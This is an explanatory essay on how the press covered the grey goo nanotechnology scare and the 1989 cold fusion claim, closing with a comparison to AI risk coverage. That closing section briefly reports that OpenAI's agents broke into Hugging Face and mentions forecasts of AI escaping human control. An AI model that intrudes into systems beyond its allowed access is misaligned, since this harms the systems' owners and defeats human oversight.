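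Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the width of a human hair. Most products sold as nanotechnology are improved materials, such as stain-resistant trousers and clear sunscreens. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the word, envisioned something far more ambitious.

### Assemblers and grey goo

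In the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build objects by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right place to bond. An assembler could build almost anything, including copies of itself, so a factory could start with one machine and soon have billions.

An assembler that escaped and kept copying itself could be catastrophic. Drexler imagined one that makes a copy every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one machine would have become about 69 billion. Within two days, if nothing stopped them, the copies would outweigh the Earth. "Grey goo" is the usual name for this spreading mass of machines that consumes everything in its path.

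The calculation leaves out the fact that real machines would need energy and suitable raw materials, and would soon run short of both. An article about the scenario in The New Atlantis, an American journal of technology and society, argued that people were more likely to deliberately use such machines as weapons.

### From a magazine to a prince

The idea reached a wide audience in April 2000, when *Wired* published Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy was the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so readers could not easily dismiss him as someone who hated technology. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines might all copy themselves out of control, and that scientists should give up some kinds of research.

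In November 2002 Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel in which a swarm of self-replicating nanomachines escapes from a laboratory and hunts people. The following spring, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo. The prince wrote in July 2004 that he had never used the term and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. He was worried about less exotic side effects, and mentioned thalidomide, a drug that had caused severe birth defects.

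In *Imagining nanotechnology*, Gaskell, Ten Eyck and colleagues (2005) coded whether articles on nanotechnology published in the *New York Times* and the London *Independent* between 1990 and 2003 described benefits or risks. Three sources dominated the growing coverage of risk in 2002 and 2003: Crichton's novel, a speech by Prince Charles and a report by the ETC Group, an environmental campaign organisation. Mentions of benefits also grew, and were much more common in the *New York Times*.

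The *New York Times* printed only 110 articles on nanotechnology in 14 years, about one every seven weeks, and the *Independent* printed only 66. Gaskell and colleagues therefore thought it unlikely that the coverage had yet affected public opinion much. They left out the *Guardian*, whose position they found "rather negative", so British readers may have seen gloomier coverage than the comparison suggests.

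### Did grey goo frighten many people?

Surveys from the period suggest that coverage did not make the public afraid of nanotechnology. *Nanotechnology and the Public* (Flagg, 2005) reviews 20 research documents for a network of science museums. They include two telephone surveys from 2004. Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie conducted one, and *The public and nanotechnology* (Scheufele and Lewenstein, 2005) uses the other to study how people form opinions about a technology they know little about.

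| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| William Bainbridge, 2001 | 3,909 volunteers online | Fewer than 10% agreed that new technologies, including nanotechnology, threaten to make humans an endangered species |
| Gaskell and colleagues, autumn 2002 | About 15,000 Europeans | 6% expected nanotechnology to make life worse |
| Gaskell and colleagues, winter 2002–03 | About 850 Americans | 4% expected nanotechnology to make life worse |
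| Cobb and Macoubrie, 2004 | 1,536 Americans | Runaway nano-robots came last of five risks to avoid; loss of privacy came first, with 32% |
| Scheufele and Lewenstein, 2004 | 706 Americans | 16% agreed that nanotechnology may lead to the uncontrollable spread of self-replicating robots; 60% agreed that it may lead to a loss of privacy |

Bainbridge's statement repeats a line printed under the title of Joy's essay almost word for word, so it is a fairly direct test of whether people believed Joy. But people who volunteer for an online survey about technology probably like technology more than most people do. The European interviews took place before *Prey* came out, so they can't measure the novel's effect. The two surveys from 2004 are the best evidence because they came after the essay, the novel and the stories about the prince.

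Even the 16% may overstate the fear, because someone who agrees that a thing "may" happen could still think it very unlikely. *Terminator* had also given people the idea of murderous machines long before Joy did.

Cobb and Macoubrie also asked about the novel *Prey*. Only 8% of their respondents, about 120 people, had read it or talked about it, and this group did not judge the balance of risks and benefits significantly differently from the other respondents. With so few people, the survey could easily have missed a gap of several percentage points. Flagg also describes an analysis of Amazon purchases in which people who bought *Prey* were not especially likely to buy factual books on nanotechnology.

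The novel *Prey* did teach some people the word "nanotechnology". In the blog post *Let Us Prey*, the historian of technology McCray (2013) recalls his surprise that his father had heard of nanotechnology, and concludes that his father must have picked up the novel from a bookshelf during a visit. In a 2006 survey that McCray cites, about 70% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the subject, although *The New Atlantis* had written in early 2004 that very few technologies had been so feared in advance.

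### Judging without knowing

People still gave opinions when pollsters asked. Most rely on mental shortcuts, as when they choose a large airline because it seems safer. Scheufele borrows the phrase "low-information rationality" for this, because few people have a good reason to study molecular engineering before answering a survey.

News coverage can supply such a shortcut. In the 2004 survey, people who followed science news closely were more supportive of nanotechnology. Knowing more facts about it made no significant difference once Scheufele and Lewenstein accounted for other characteristics. The news may have left people with a general impression that nanotechnology was promising, even if they forgot the details. UW–Madison's *Study examines public attitudes on nanotechnology* presents this as a reason for scientists to reach the mainstream media before their opponents do. But people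 who already like technology are more likely to read science news, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, ran an experiment on 1,862 Americans to test how information affects views of nanotechnology. About 1,500 read only a short definition of it. Roughly 350 others also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as cheaper energy, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in particles. Neither paragraph mentioned self-replicating machines. Everyone then rated nanotechnology on a four-point scale, where 4 meant its benefits would greatly outweigh its risks.

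The average barely differed, at 2.66 without the extra information and 2.65 with it. But people with different cultural values responded in opposite ways:

| Cultural values | Definition only | Definition and balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Favour social hierarchy and individual freedom | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Favour equality and collective responsibility | 2.73 | 2.57 |

Balanced, unexciting text distorted the beliefs of at least one group. The first group's average moved closer to the best-supported score only if that score is above 2.73, the midpoint of the group's move, and the second group's average moved closer only if that score is below 2.65. The effect was modest, and the estimates are rough because so few people read the extra paragraphs. *Nature Nanotechnology* later published the study as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

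The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that learning about nanotechnology makes people like it. Among participants who had read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group also worried less about mad cow disease, guns and pornography, and knowing about nanotechnology can't explain that. Kahan and colleagues think individualistic values lead people both to take an interest in new technology and to worry less about risks.

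Discussing risks openly need not reduce public support either. Cobb later ran a survey experiment on using nanotechnology to treat or enhance the human body. According to NC State, mentioning the risks as well as the benefits increased support among people who had heard of nanotechnology and reduced it only slightly among those who had not.

### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, was Drexler's best-known critic and a leading campaigner for federal nanotechnology funding. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a chemical reaction. He said these fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, and so sticky that they could not release the atoms they held.

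Drexler replied with an open letter, and in December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* published the full exchange. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduces the four letters, which run roughly as follows:

1. Drexler says that assemblers need no such fingers. Like enzymes in living cells, they would work without them, by putting whole reactive molecules in position instead of handling atoms one at a time.
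2. Smalley answers that enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern technology.
3. Drexler explains that atoms stay bonded to their neighbours as molecules react, so nothing has to hold them separately. The design contains no enzymes. It is a factory on a desktop, with computer-controlled conveyors and arms that press molecules together, and no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots".
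4. Smalley objects that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. Drexler has given no convincing reason to think that the list of reactions that would work is anything but "very, very short".

Smalley's argument about water was weak, because chemists carry out many reactions without water and some enzymes work in other liquids. In a 2004 letter, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse the argument. Drexler co-founded the institute and it promotes his ideas, so it isn't a neutral source, but nothing in the exchange answers the objections to Smalley's argument.

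Smalley's objection in the last letter was much better. Drexler had calculations and computer models, but no experiment had shown that a machine could reliably build complicated objects in this way. Smalley then went too far when he took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a silent admission that assemblers were impossible. Nobody has built one since, which is some evidence for Smalley, though few people have had the money to try.

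Smalley finished by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston, who had written essays beforehand on "Why I Am a Nanogeek". Nearly half of the 30 best essays assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most expressed deep worry about them.

Those essays are poor evidence of how children in general felt, since they were the best of several hundred written by pupils who were preparing to hear a talk on nanotechnology. Adults in the 2004 surveys were much calmer. Smalley may have been subject to the third-person effect, people's tendency to think the media influence others more than themselves.

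### Were scientists afraid of a backlash?

Many of nanotechnology's supporters expected grey goo to turn the public against the field. NISE Network's *Public Perception* describes researchers, officials and investors who worried that nightmare stories would ruin support for all of it, as they thought had happened with nuclear power and genetically modified food. Baum records that Smalley shared this fear. Someone who wants the government to spend billions on nanotechnology has an obvious reason to insist that its most frightening version is impossible.

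That doesn't show that Smalley's chemical objections were insincere, and other scientists had doubts long before any public scare. *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) attacked a "Cult of Nanotechnology" for the way it imagined working with atoms, ten years before Joy's essay. MIT Technology Review adds that the Foresight Institute's links with cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, damaged its reputation among mainstream researchers. Fear of a backlash probably made scientists reject Drexler's programme more loudly and less patiently, but it would have met plenty of resistance anyway.

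Drexler's defenders thought the denials were dangerous. In The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly*, Drexler accuses Smalley of trying to calm the public with "false denials" of what advanced nanotechnology could do. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicts that denying both the promise and the danger will backfire. Drexler had always argued that the risk of abuse made more research urgent for the United States and its allies, so he did not mean his warnings as a reason to stop.

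*The New Atlantis* argued that politicians were paying for nanotechnology because they believed in Drexler's version of it. It quoted Representative Michael Burgess, who told the House that the world was moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". If that is right, researchers on Smalley's side, who thought assemblers were nonsense, still benefited from the excitement about them. But members of Congress also talked a great deal about cancer treatments, faster computers and a trillion-dollar market, so Drexler's vision doesn't fully explain the funding.

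### What happened to the study?

The House debated its nanotechnology bill on 7 May 2003. In Congressional Record's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), Representative Ralph Hall says that some of the concerns "seem more in the realm of science fiction", but that the possible effects of tiny particles on health and the environment are "very real issues". Representative Brad Sherman wondered whether new forms of intelligence might one day regard humans as pets, but he didn't want to stop the research. The House approved $2.4 billion over three years by 405 votes to 19, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003).

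The House bill included a study of whether molecular manufacturing, Drexler's later term for building with assemblers, was feasible. By the autumn the study was missing from the Senate's version, as the blogger Howard Lovy noticed on Nanobot (2003). Congress ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves without a machine to position them, as soap molecules do when they form the skin of a bubble. Scientists already knew this worked, so the new study would not address the question Drexler's supporters wanted answered.

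The NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, seems to have helped remove the original study. *The New Atlantis* reports that one of the group's officials admitted approaching Senator John McCain's staff about it. The group's president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked the idea of a plot and said that neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*). Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology replied in Nanotechnology Now (2003) that the only way to judge molecular manufacturing was to study it. Phoenix was right, since a finding that assemblers were impossible would have been the best answer to public fear.

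The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) still addresses part of the frightening scenario. A separate section orders a study of responsible development that covers self-replicating machines, their release into the environment, and the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence. Congress therefore asked for advice on guarding against self-replicating machines, but did not directly ask whether anyone could build Drexler's factories.

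The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, partly corrected this. Its *Statement of Task* shows that the reviewers worked from the Act's instructions, but their 2006 report also considered Drexler's proposals. They concluded that nobody could yet predict how well the manufacturing he proposed would work and recommended funding experiments to find out, a position less dismissive than Smalley's and more cautious than Drexler's.

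The Act promoted nanotechnology and did not restrict it, authorising about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. If legislators feared grey goo, that fear did not reduce the funding.

### From robots to particles

The more ordinary danger was that small particles might be poisonous. A material can behave differently when it is finely divided, partly because more of it is exposed. A gram of particles 10 nanometres across has 100 times the surface area of a gram of particles 1,000 nanometres across, so more of it can react with whatever it touches. Some particles are also small enough to travel deep into the lungs.

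In June 2003, a few weeks after the headlines about Prince Charles, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. In their July 2004 report, the two academies found no evidence that self-replicating machines were likely in the foreseeable future, and advised regulators to concentrate on manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes (minute tubes of carbon). They wanted safety rules to treat these as new substances, even when the same chemical was already in use in a coarser form, and companies to avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known.

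Later research supported that priority. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues reported that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation in mice, while short or tangled ones did not. Members of the public had already compared nanotechnology to asbestos. In 2005 Macoubrie held 12 discussion groups in three American cities and reported in *Informed Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology and Trust in Government* that participants drew on the examples of asbestos, dioxin and nuclear power. Their main concerns included health, unpredictable consequences and weak regulation, but most thought a ban would be an overreaction.

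If anything, people worried too little about nanoparticles. Big Think describes a 2007 study by Scheufele and colleagues in which experts were more concerned than the public about nanotechnology's risks to health and the environment. If those experts were right, a frightening but accurate story about nanotubes would have made many readers' beliefs more accurate.

Attention to grey goo in newspapers and Congress could have crowded out this concern. The best evidence that it did is that the House rejected an amendment by Representative Chris Bell that would have specified research on toxicity. But AIP explains that the science committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, preferred to build the study of nanotechnology's effects on society into the wider programme, so members may have rejected the amendment without thinking toxicity unimportant. Hall had also used the science-fiction worries to introduce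 the real ones. Experiments on AI have likewise found no reliable sign that extinction headlines distract readers from present harms.

There is a better case that the alarm helped, at least in Britain. The ETC Group's report, which had fed the alarm, also raised the question of toxic particles, and the prince's reported fears made the subject hard for the government to ignore. Ministers had also just been through a bitter public argument over genetically modified food, which gave them another reason to act. In the United States, the National Science Foundation began funding a centre at Rice University in 2001 to study nanotechnology's environmental effects. This was before *Prey* appeared, so American research on the problem did not depend on the novel.

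Attention to nanotechnology's risks did not guarantee money to study them. The Act authorised $5.5 million for the Environmental Protection Agency's nanotechnology work in 2005, less than 1% of the total it authorised for that year, although other agencies could also pay for safety research. In Britain, the Royal Society's report recommended a dedicated centre to study the effects of nanoparticles, but the government declined to fund it.

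## What did coverage of cold fusion do, and how was it corrected?

On 23 March 1989 two chemists, Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a glass jar. Unlike the argument about grey goo, this claim could be tested in hundreds of laboratories, and some started the next morning. Newspapers spread the claim and, for several weeks, made it look better supported than it was. By early May most physicists had rejected it.

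### What the chemists claimed

Fusion, the process that powers the sun, joins light atomic nuclei. Nuclei carry a positive charge and repel one another, so they normally fuse only at enormous temperatures or pressures. Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask* estimates that by 1989 physicists had spent 30 years and perhaps $10 billion on controlled fusion without getting any useful energy.

Pons and Fleischmann used equipment simple enough for a first-year chemistry class. They placed one palladium and one platinum electrode in a jar of heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. An electric current split the water, and deuterium seeped into the palladium. The chemists claimed that the jar gave off heat four times as fast as they supplied electrical energy, and that the extra heat came from deuterium nuclei fusing inside the palladium.

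According to established physics, fusion in the jar should also have released neutrons. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release a neutron about half the time. Each fusion yields roughly 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so one watt of heat requires about 1.7 trillion fusions a second. That should produce more than 800 billion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone who stood next to the jar for an hour.

Ordinary fusion producing the heat that Pons and Fleischmann reported would have exposed them to dangerous radiation, yet they were in good health. Pons said the heat was a billion times more than the fusion products they had detected could explain, and they attributed most of it to a "hitherto unknown nuclear process". Their claim therefore required nuclei to overcome their repulsion at room temperature and then fuse without the usual amounts of fusion products, both of which would have been surprising.

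### The press conference

The chemists had a rival in Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, who was about to report far weaker signs of fusion, a few neutrons and no extra heat. According to Physics Today, the two groups had agreed to send their papers to *Nature* together on 24 March. The University of Utah held its press conference the day before.

The *Financial Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* published the story that morning. *Cold Fusion* (Krivit, 2006) quotes the *Financial Times* as writing that the "discovery will transform the outlook for the world's energy supplies". In the evening, Dan Rather of CBS called it "a remarkable breakthrough". As with much health news, the exaggeration began at the source, since Fleischmann had told reporters that it would be fairly easy to turn the discovery into a usable technology.

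The chemists announced their result before publishing it. This didn't make it wrong, but other scientists heard about the experiment before they could read how to repeat it, and the chemists withheld some details because of patents. When *Nature* asked for more information, they replied that they were too busy and withdrew their paper. Another journal published a short version in April, followed by a page of corrections.

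| Date in 1989 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Two newspapers report the claim, and the university holds its press conference |
| 6 April | A House subcommittee votes to move $5 million from conventional fusion research to cold fusion |
| 7 April | The state of Utah commits $5 million |
| 10 April | Texas A&M University reports extra heat and Georgia Tech reports neutrons; Georgia Tech retracts within a week |
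| 12 April | About 7,000 chemists cheer Pons at a meeting in Dallas |
| 26 April | Pons and Fleischmann appear before the House science committee |
| 1–2 May | Physicists present about 40 papers on cold fusion in Baltimore, nearly all of them critical |
| Mid-July | A Department of Energy panel finds the evidence unpersuasive in its interim report |
| 21 July | Utah releases its $5 million to a new cold fusion institute |
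| 2 November | The department's advisory board accepts the panel's final report |

### Science by newspaper and fax

Scientists who wanted to repeat the experiment had to get their instructions from the news. Bruce Lewenstein, who studies science communication at Cornell University, collected interviews, faxes and broadcasts from those weeks. His *Horká historie studené fúze* (1996), the Czech translation of a 1992 article, describes how students at Caltech worked out the size of the jar from a photograph in the *Los Angeles Times*, using Pons's fingers for scale. Others studied recordings of television news from Salt Lake City to see where the electrodes went. The head of MIT's chemistry department told *Physics Today* that a team of nearly 40 people there began each day by "reviewing the rumors".

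Some reporters became go-betweens for scientists. David Ansley of the *San Jose Mercury News* faxed Jones's unpublished manuscript to scientists at other institutions and called them for comments. He also took their technical questions to a vice-president of the University of Utah and passed on the answers, which the scientists found too simple to be useful.

News coverage made the evidence for cold fusion look stronger than it was because laboratories announced positive results first. Researchers who detected something could call a press conference that afternoon, while those who detected nothing would usually suspect their equipment and try again. Suppose 100 laboratories test an effect that doesn't exist, and 5 mistake a faulty reading for success. If those 5 announce their results while the other 95 are still checking, newspaper readers see 5 confirmations and no failures.

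Lewenstein lists nine headlines from American newspapers between 13 and 20 April, and none of them reports a failed attempt. By the end of the month, about a dozen laboratories had publicly confirmed some part of the claim, while Pons spoke of more than sixty. The Georgia Tech team had made a basic error. Texas A&M later retreated from its results too, but so vaguely that it added to the confusion.

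Television also supplied evidence against the claim. Pons and Fleischmann had presented a gamma-ray graph as evidence that their jar was producing neutrons. An MIT group that doubted this took an important part of its evidence from a graph broadcast by a Utah station, KSL-TV. The American Physical Society's *Press Release for Special Sessions on Cold Fusion* (1989) lists the faults: the peak in the graph was narrower than the detector could have produced, a bump that should have accompanied it was missing, and the chemists had overestimated the rate of neutron production by a factor of 40.

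Lewenstein's *From Fax to Facts* (1995) concludes that more communication can make scientific knowledge less stable, at least early in a controversy. But he also thought that easy access to information might have helped scientists reach a sound judgement sooner, according to Aarhus University's *New paper from the 14th International Public Communication of Science and Technology*. Both effects seem to have occurred with cold fusion. Faxes and phone calls spread the false confirmations, and a month later helped physicists learn that their colleagues had also found nothing.

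Lewenstein studied scientists and reporters, not the public, so his work can't show how many ordinary readers believed in cold fusion or for how long.

In his 1992 essay *The Ballad of Pons and Fleischmann*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn examined how experiment and storytelling together made cold fusion credible and then discredited it. The public presentation mattered because hardly anyone could inspect the experiment. Pons posed for photographers holding the jar. The photographs showed how simple the equipment was but gave no evidence that fusion had taken place inside it.

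### Asking Congress for money

Politicians responded within two weeks. Robert Walker, the senior Republican on the House science committee, persuaded a subcommittee to redirect $5 million to cold fusion on 6 April, and Utah committed its own $5 million the next day. At the hearing on 26 April, Walker was ready to support $25 million. The committee's chairman, Robert Roe, suggested that "we may be witnessing the cold fusion revolution". These remarks are in the official transcript, *Recent Developments in Fusion Energy Research* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 1989).

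The University of Utah's president, Chase Peterson, wanted the $25 million to go towards a $100 million institute on his campus. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Asked for Fusion Study Funds* reports that the university's consultant, Ira Magaziner, warned of a coordinated Japanese effort to develop the technology. More than thirty years later, witnesses at Senate hearings on AI gave much the same warning about China.

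Some committee members were more cautious. James Scheuer of New York called the process "more confusion than cold fusion" and worried that the wish to protect future profits had displaced peer review. Others made their support conditional on confirmation. The full committee later refused to move even the first $5 million, so despite its early enthusiasm, Congress didn't redirect the money.

The hearing also sped up the correction. Scientists around the country stayed up to watch recordings of it, and many were furious that the chemists were asking for public money before anyone had properly confirmed their work. Nathan Lewis, who led Caltech's chemical experiments, had decided against publicising his negative results. After a night watching the recording, he told the university's press officer to publicise them.

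### Baltimore

Lewis and a Caltech theorist, Steven Koonin, gave the most influential talks at the American Physical Society's meeting in Baltimore on 1 May. Lewis had found no sign of fusion, and he showed that the chemists' figures for extra heat depended on questionable assumptions about how much heat the jar should have produced without fusion.

An invented example shows how such an error could arise. Suppose the current supplies 10 watts, and the experimenters assume that 2 of them go into splitting water into gas that leaves the jar. They expect 8 watts of heat but measure 9, so they announce that fusion supplied the extra watt. If half the gas recombined into water before escaping, it released 1 watt of heat, which accounts for the whole excess.

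One obvious check was to run the same experiment with ordinary water, which shouldn't produce the claimed fusion. Heat from ordinary water would have suggested a chemical effect or a faulty measurement. Early in April, Pons said they hadn't run this check. A week later he said they had, and that the result was not entirely negative.

Koonin blamed the affair on the two chemists' incompetence and delusion, and the press quoted him widely. Anderson observed in *The Tempest In A Test Tube* that cold fusion ended as it had begun, "in a theatrical performance before a packed house". Reporters who couldn't judge the measurements could still see whom the audience believed. But the physicists also gave other experts enough detail to check their criticisms, which the chemists had not done for their own claims in March.

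The number of newspaper articles then fell sharply. Many reporters had decided the story was over, although a conference in Santa Fe later in May examined the technical questions more thoroughly than the Baltimore meeting had.

### The panel's report

The Department of Energy's panel visited six laboratories, including those of both Utah groups. Its members noted that some experiments had found neutrons near the natural background level, but a trillion times too few to account for the claimed heat. In deliberations, they estimated that the search had so far cost about $30 million in the United States and $40 million worldwide. Cold fusion work also took over a nuclear astrophysics facility at Caltech for months, according to Engineering & Science's *Quest for Fusion* (1989).

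In July the panel advised against special research centres, as the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research* reported. Utah funded one anyway less than a week later, and it closed in 1991.

The press treated the July report as the end of cold fusion, but the panel also saw unresolved scientific questions and favoured modest support for careful experiments. Its co-chairman Norman Ramsey, who had just won a Nobel Prize, thought even the final report was too negative. He threatened to resign unless the panel added a preamble saying that nobody could yet categorically prove or disprove every claim. He told Physics Today that the panel had chosen the word "persuasive" deliberately, and that "That's not to say it's untrue."

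The correction went slightly too far, as some corrections of AI stories have. Someone who read the articles declaring cold fusion dead would have been right to stop expecting cheap energy from it, but might also have thought that scientists had no questions left about it.

### What lasted

In 1994, the Caltech physicist David Goodstein called cold fusion "a pariah field" in Engineering & Science. Scientific journals almost never published its papers, so the work missed out on outside criticism. Researchers who felt under siege were reluctant to criticise one another, and cranks flourished. The stigma may therefore have made bad work harder to correct.

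Some of that work was well funded. Pons and Fleischmann moved to a laboratory in France that a Toyota subsidiary had built for them, and Japan's trade ministry committed $30 million over four years to cold fusion and related research.

Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, argue that mainstream science rejected cold fusion too quickly and too scornfully. They cite David Lindley, a *Nature* editor who wondered in 1990 whether "unrestrained mockery" would have finished it off sooner. Two of the three work on cold fusion, so they have a stake in its reputation. But one of their arguments deserves an answer. Most of the failed attempts in 1989 weren't true replications, because nobody outside Utah had full instructions. MIT's well-known attempt tested a single piece of palladium, while Pons and Fleischmann said that only 10% to 20% of theirs had worked. At those rates, a laboratory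 that tested one piece would see nothing 80% to 90% of the time even if the effect were real.

That makes any single failure to find the effect weaker evidence against it, but it doesn't make the original evidence sound, since the faults in the gamma-ray graph were in the chemists' own data. And as Ramsey noted in his preamble, supporters of an effect that comes and goes for unknown reasons can explain away any experiment that fails to find it.

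Messinger and colleagues also argue that scientists should demand less evidence before investigating a claim if wrongly dismissing it would mean a great loss. This is a decent reason to fund a few more experiments on a possible source of clean energy, but not to believe that cold fusion works.

Google paid for some of those experiments. From 2015 it quietly funded about 30 researchers, at a cost of about $10 million according to *Google Funds Cold Fusion Research*. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), published in *Nature*, reported that their efforts "have yet to yield any evidence of such an effect". The researchers had learned more about how metals absorb hydrogen, and they thought cold fusion might have been dismissed too early in 1989 because nobody had properly created the conditions that supporters considered necessary. Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened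 by Google-funded scientists* (2019) did about as well as a short news story can, giving both the negative result and the researchers' case for continuing.

In February 2023, the American government's agency for high-risk energy research gave $10 million to eight projects on "low-energy nuclear reactions", the name many researchers now prefer for cold fusion, according to Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023). The agency's director, Evelyn Wang, said in the U.S. Department of Energy announcement that the teams might also "conclusively show" that the area has no promise. The grants go further than the 1989 panel, which opposed any special funding for cold fusion, but they don't vindicate Pons and Fleischmann.

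In 2025 members of the Google-funded team reported in *Nature* that they had raised the rate of fusion in palladium by about 15% by using electricity to load extra deuterium into the metal while firing deuterium at it. In *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, Ball considers the team "vindicated". The result vindicated only the team's belief that hydrogen in palladium was worth studying. The device used vastly more energy than it released, and it produced the neutrons expected from ordinary fusion.

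### Cold fusion, nanotechnology and AI

| | Cold fusion | Nanotechnology | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could scientists test the claim quickly? | Mostly, within about six weeks | Not grey goo; they could test whether particles were toxic, but over years | They can test current abilities and investigate incidents, but not forecasts of extinction |
| Who gained from exaggeration? | The University of Utah, which wanted funding and patents | Promoters seeking investment and research money; a novelist and campaigners gained from the fear | News sites, campaigners and possibly AI companies |
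| Promise or threat? | Promise | Both | Both |
| How fast did lawmakers act? | Utah committed money in 15 days; Congress held a hearing within five weeks | Congress passed a law promoting the technology more than three years after the first big scare | Politicians hold talks and hearings within days or weeks, but binding laws take much longer |
| Who lost credibility? | Pons, Fleischmann and their university, then almost everyone in the field | Drexler, among other scientists | The public has little trust in AI executives; the effect on safety researchers is unclear |

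Lawmakers probably acted fastest on cold fusion because it was easy to do so. Utah's legislators were giving money to their own state's university, and few of their voters would have objected, whereas an AI safety law would restrain a rich industry that can oppose it. The difference in speed is therefore weak evidence of how seriously politicians took each claim.

Blame was also easier to assign in 1989. Pons, Fleischmann and their university had made and promoted the claim, and journalists had repeated it. The Los Angeles Times article *Cold Fusion Dispute Boils; Panelists Ridicule Claims* describes critics attacking the university for "unabashedly hyping" the work and for asking Congress for money before anyone had replicated it. In AI coverage, the exaggeration that readers blame on a researcher may have been added by a headline writer.

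The comparison with cold fusion is limited because only some claims about AI risk can be tested now. Pons and Fleischmann made one claim, that a particular jar was already producing heat by fusion, so every good experiment that found nothing counted against them. Some claims about AI risk are similar, such as the claim that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which investigators confirmed within weeks. But others are forecasts about systems that nobody has built yet, and no experiment this year can show whether those systems will escape human control.

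Palladium also behaves the same way from one decade to the next, so a careful negative result from 1989 was still useful evidence in 2019. AI models, however, change every few months, and a test that finds a model harmless in 2024 is weak evidence about its successor in 2026. Journalists who expect AI warnings to be discredited as cold fusion was may be relying on outdated results.

Outsiders could also check claims more easily in 1989. Any well-equipped chemistry department could buy palladium and heavy water and try the experiment without permission from the University of Utah. Only an AI company can run its unreleased models, so independent researchers usually need the company's permission to check what it announces about them, whether alarming or reassuring.
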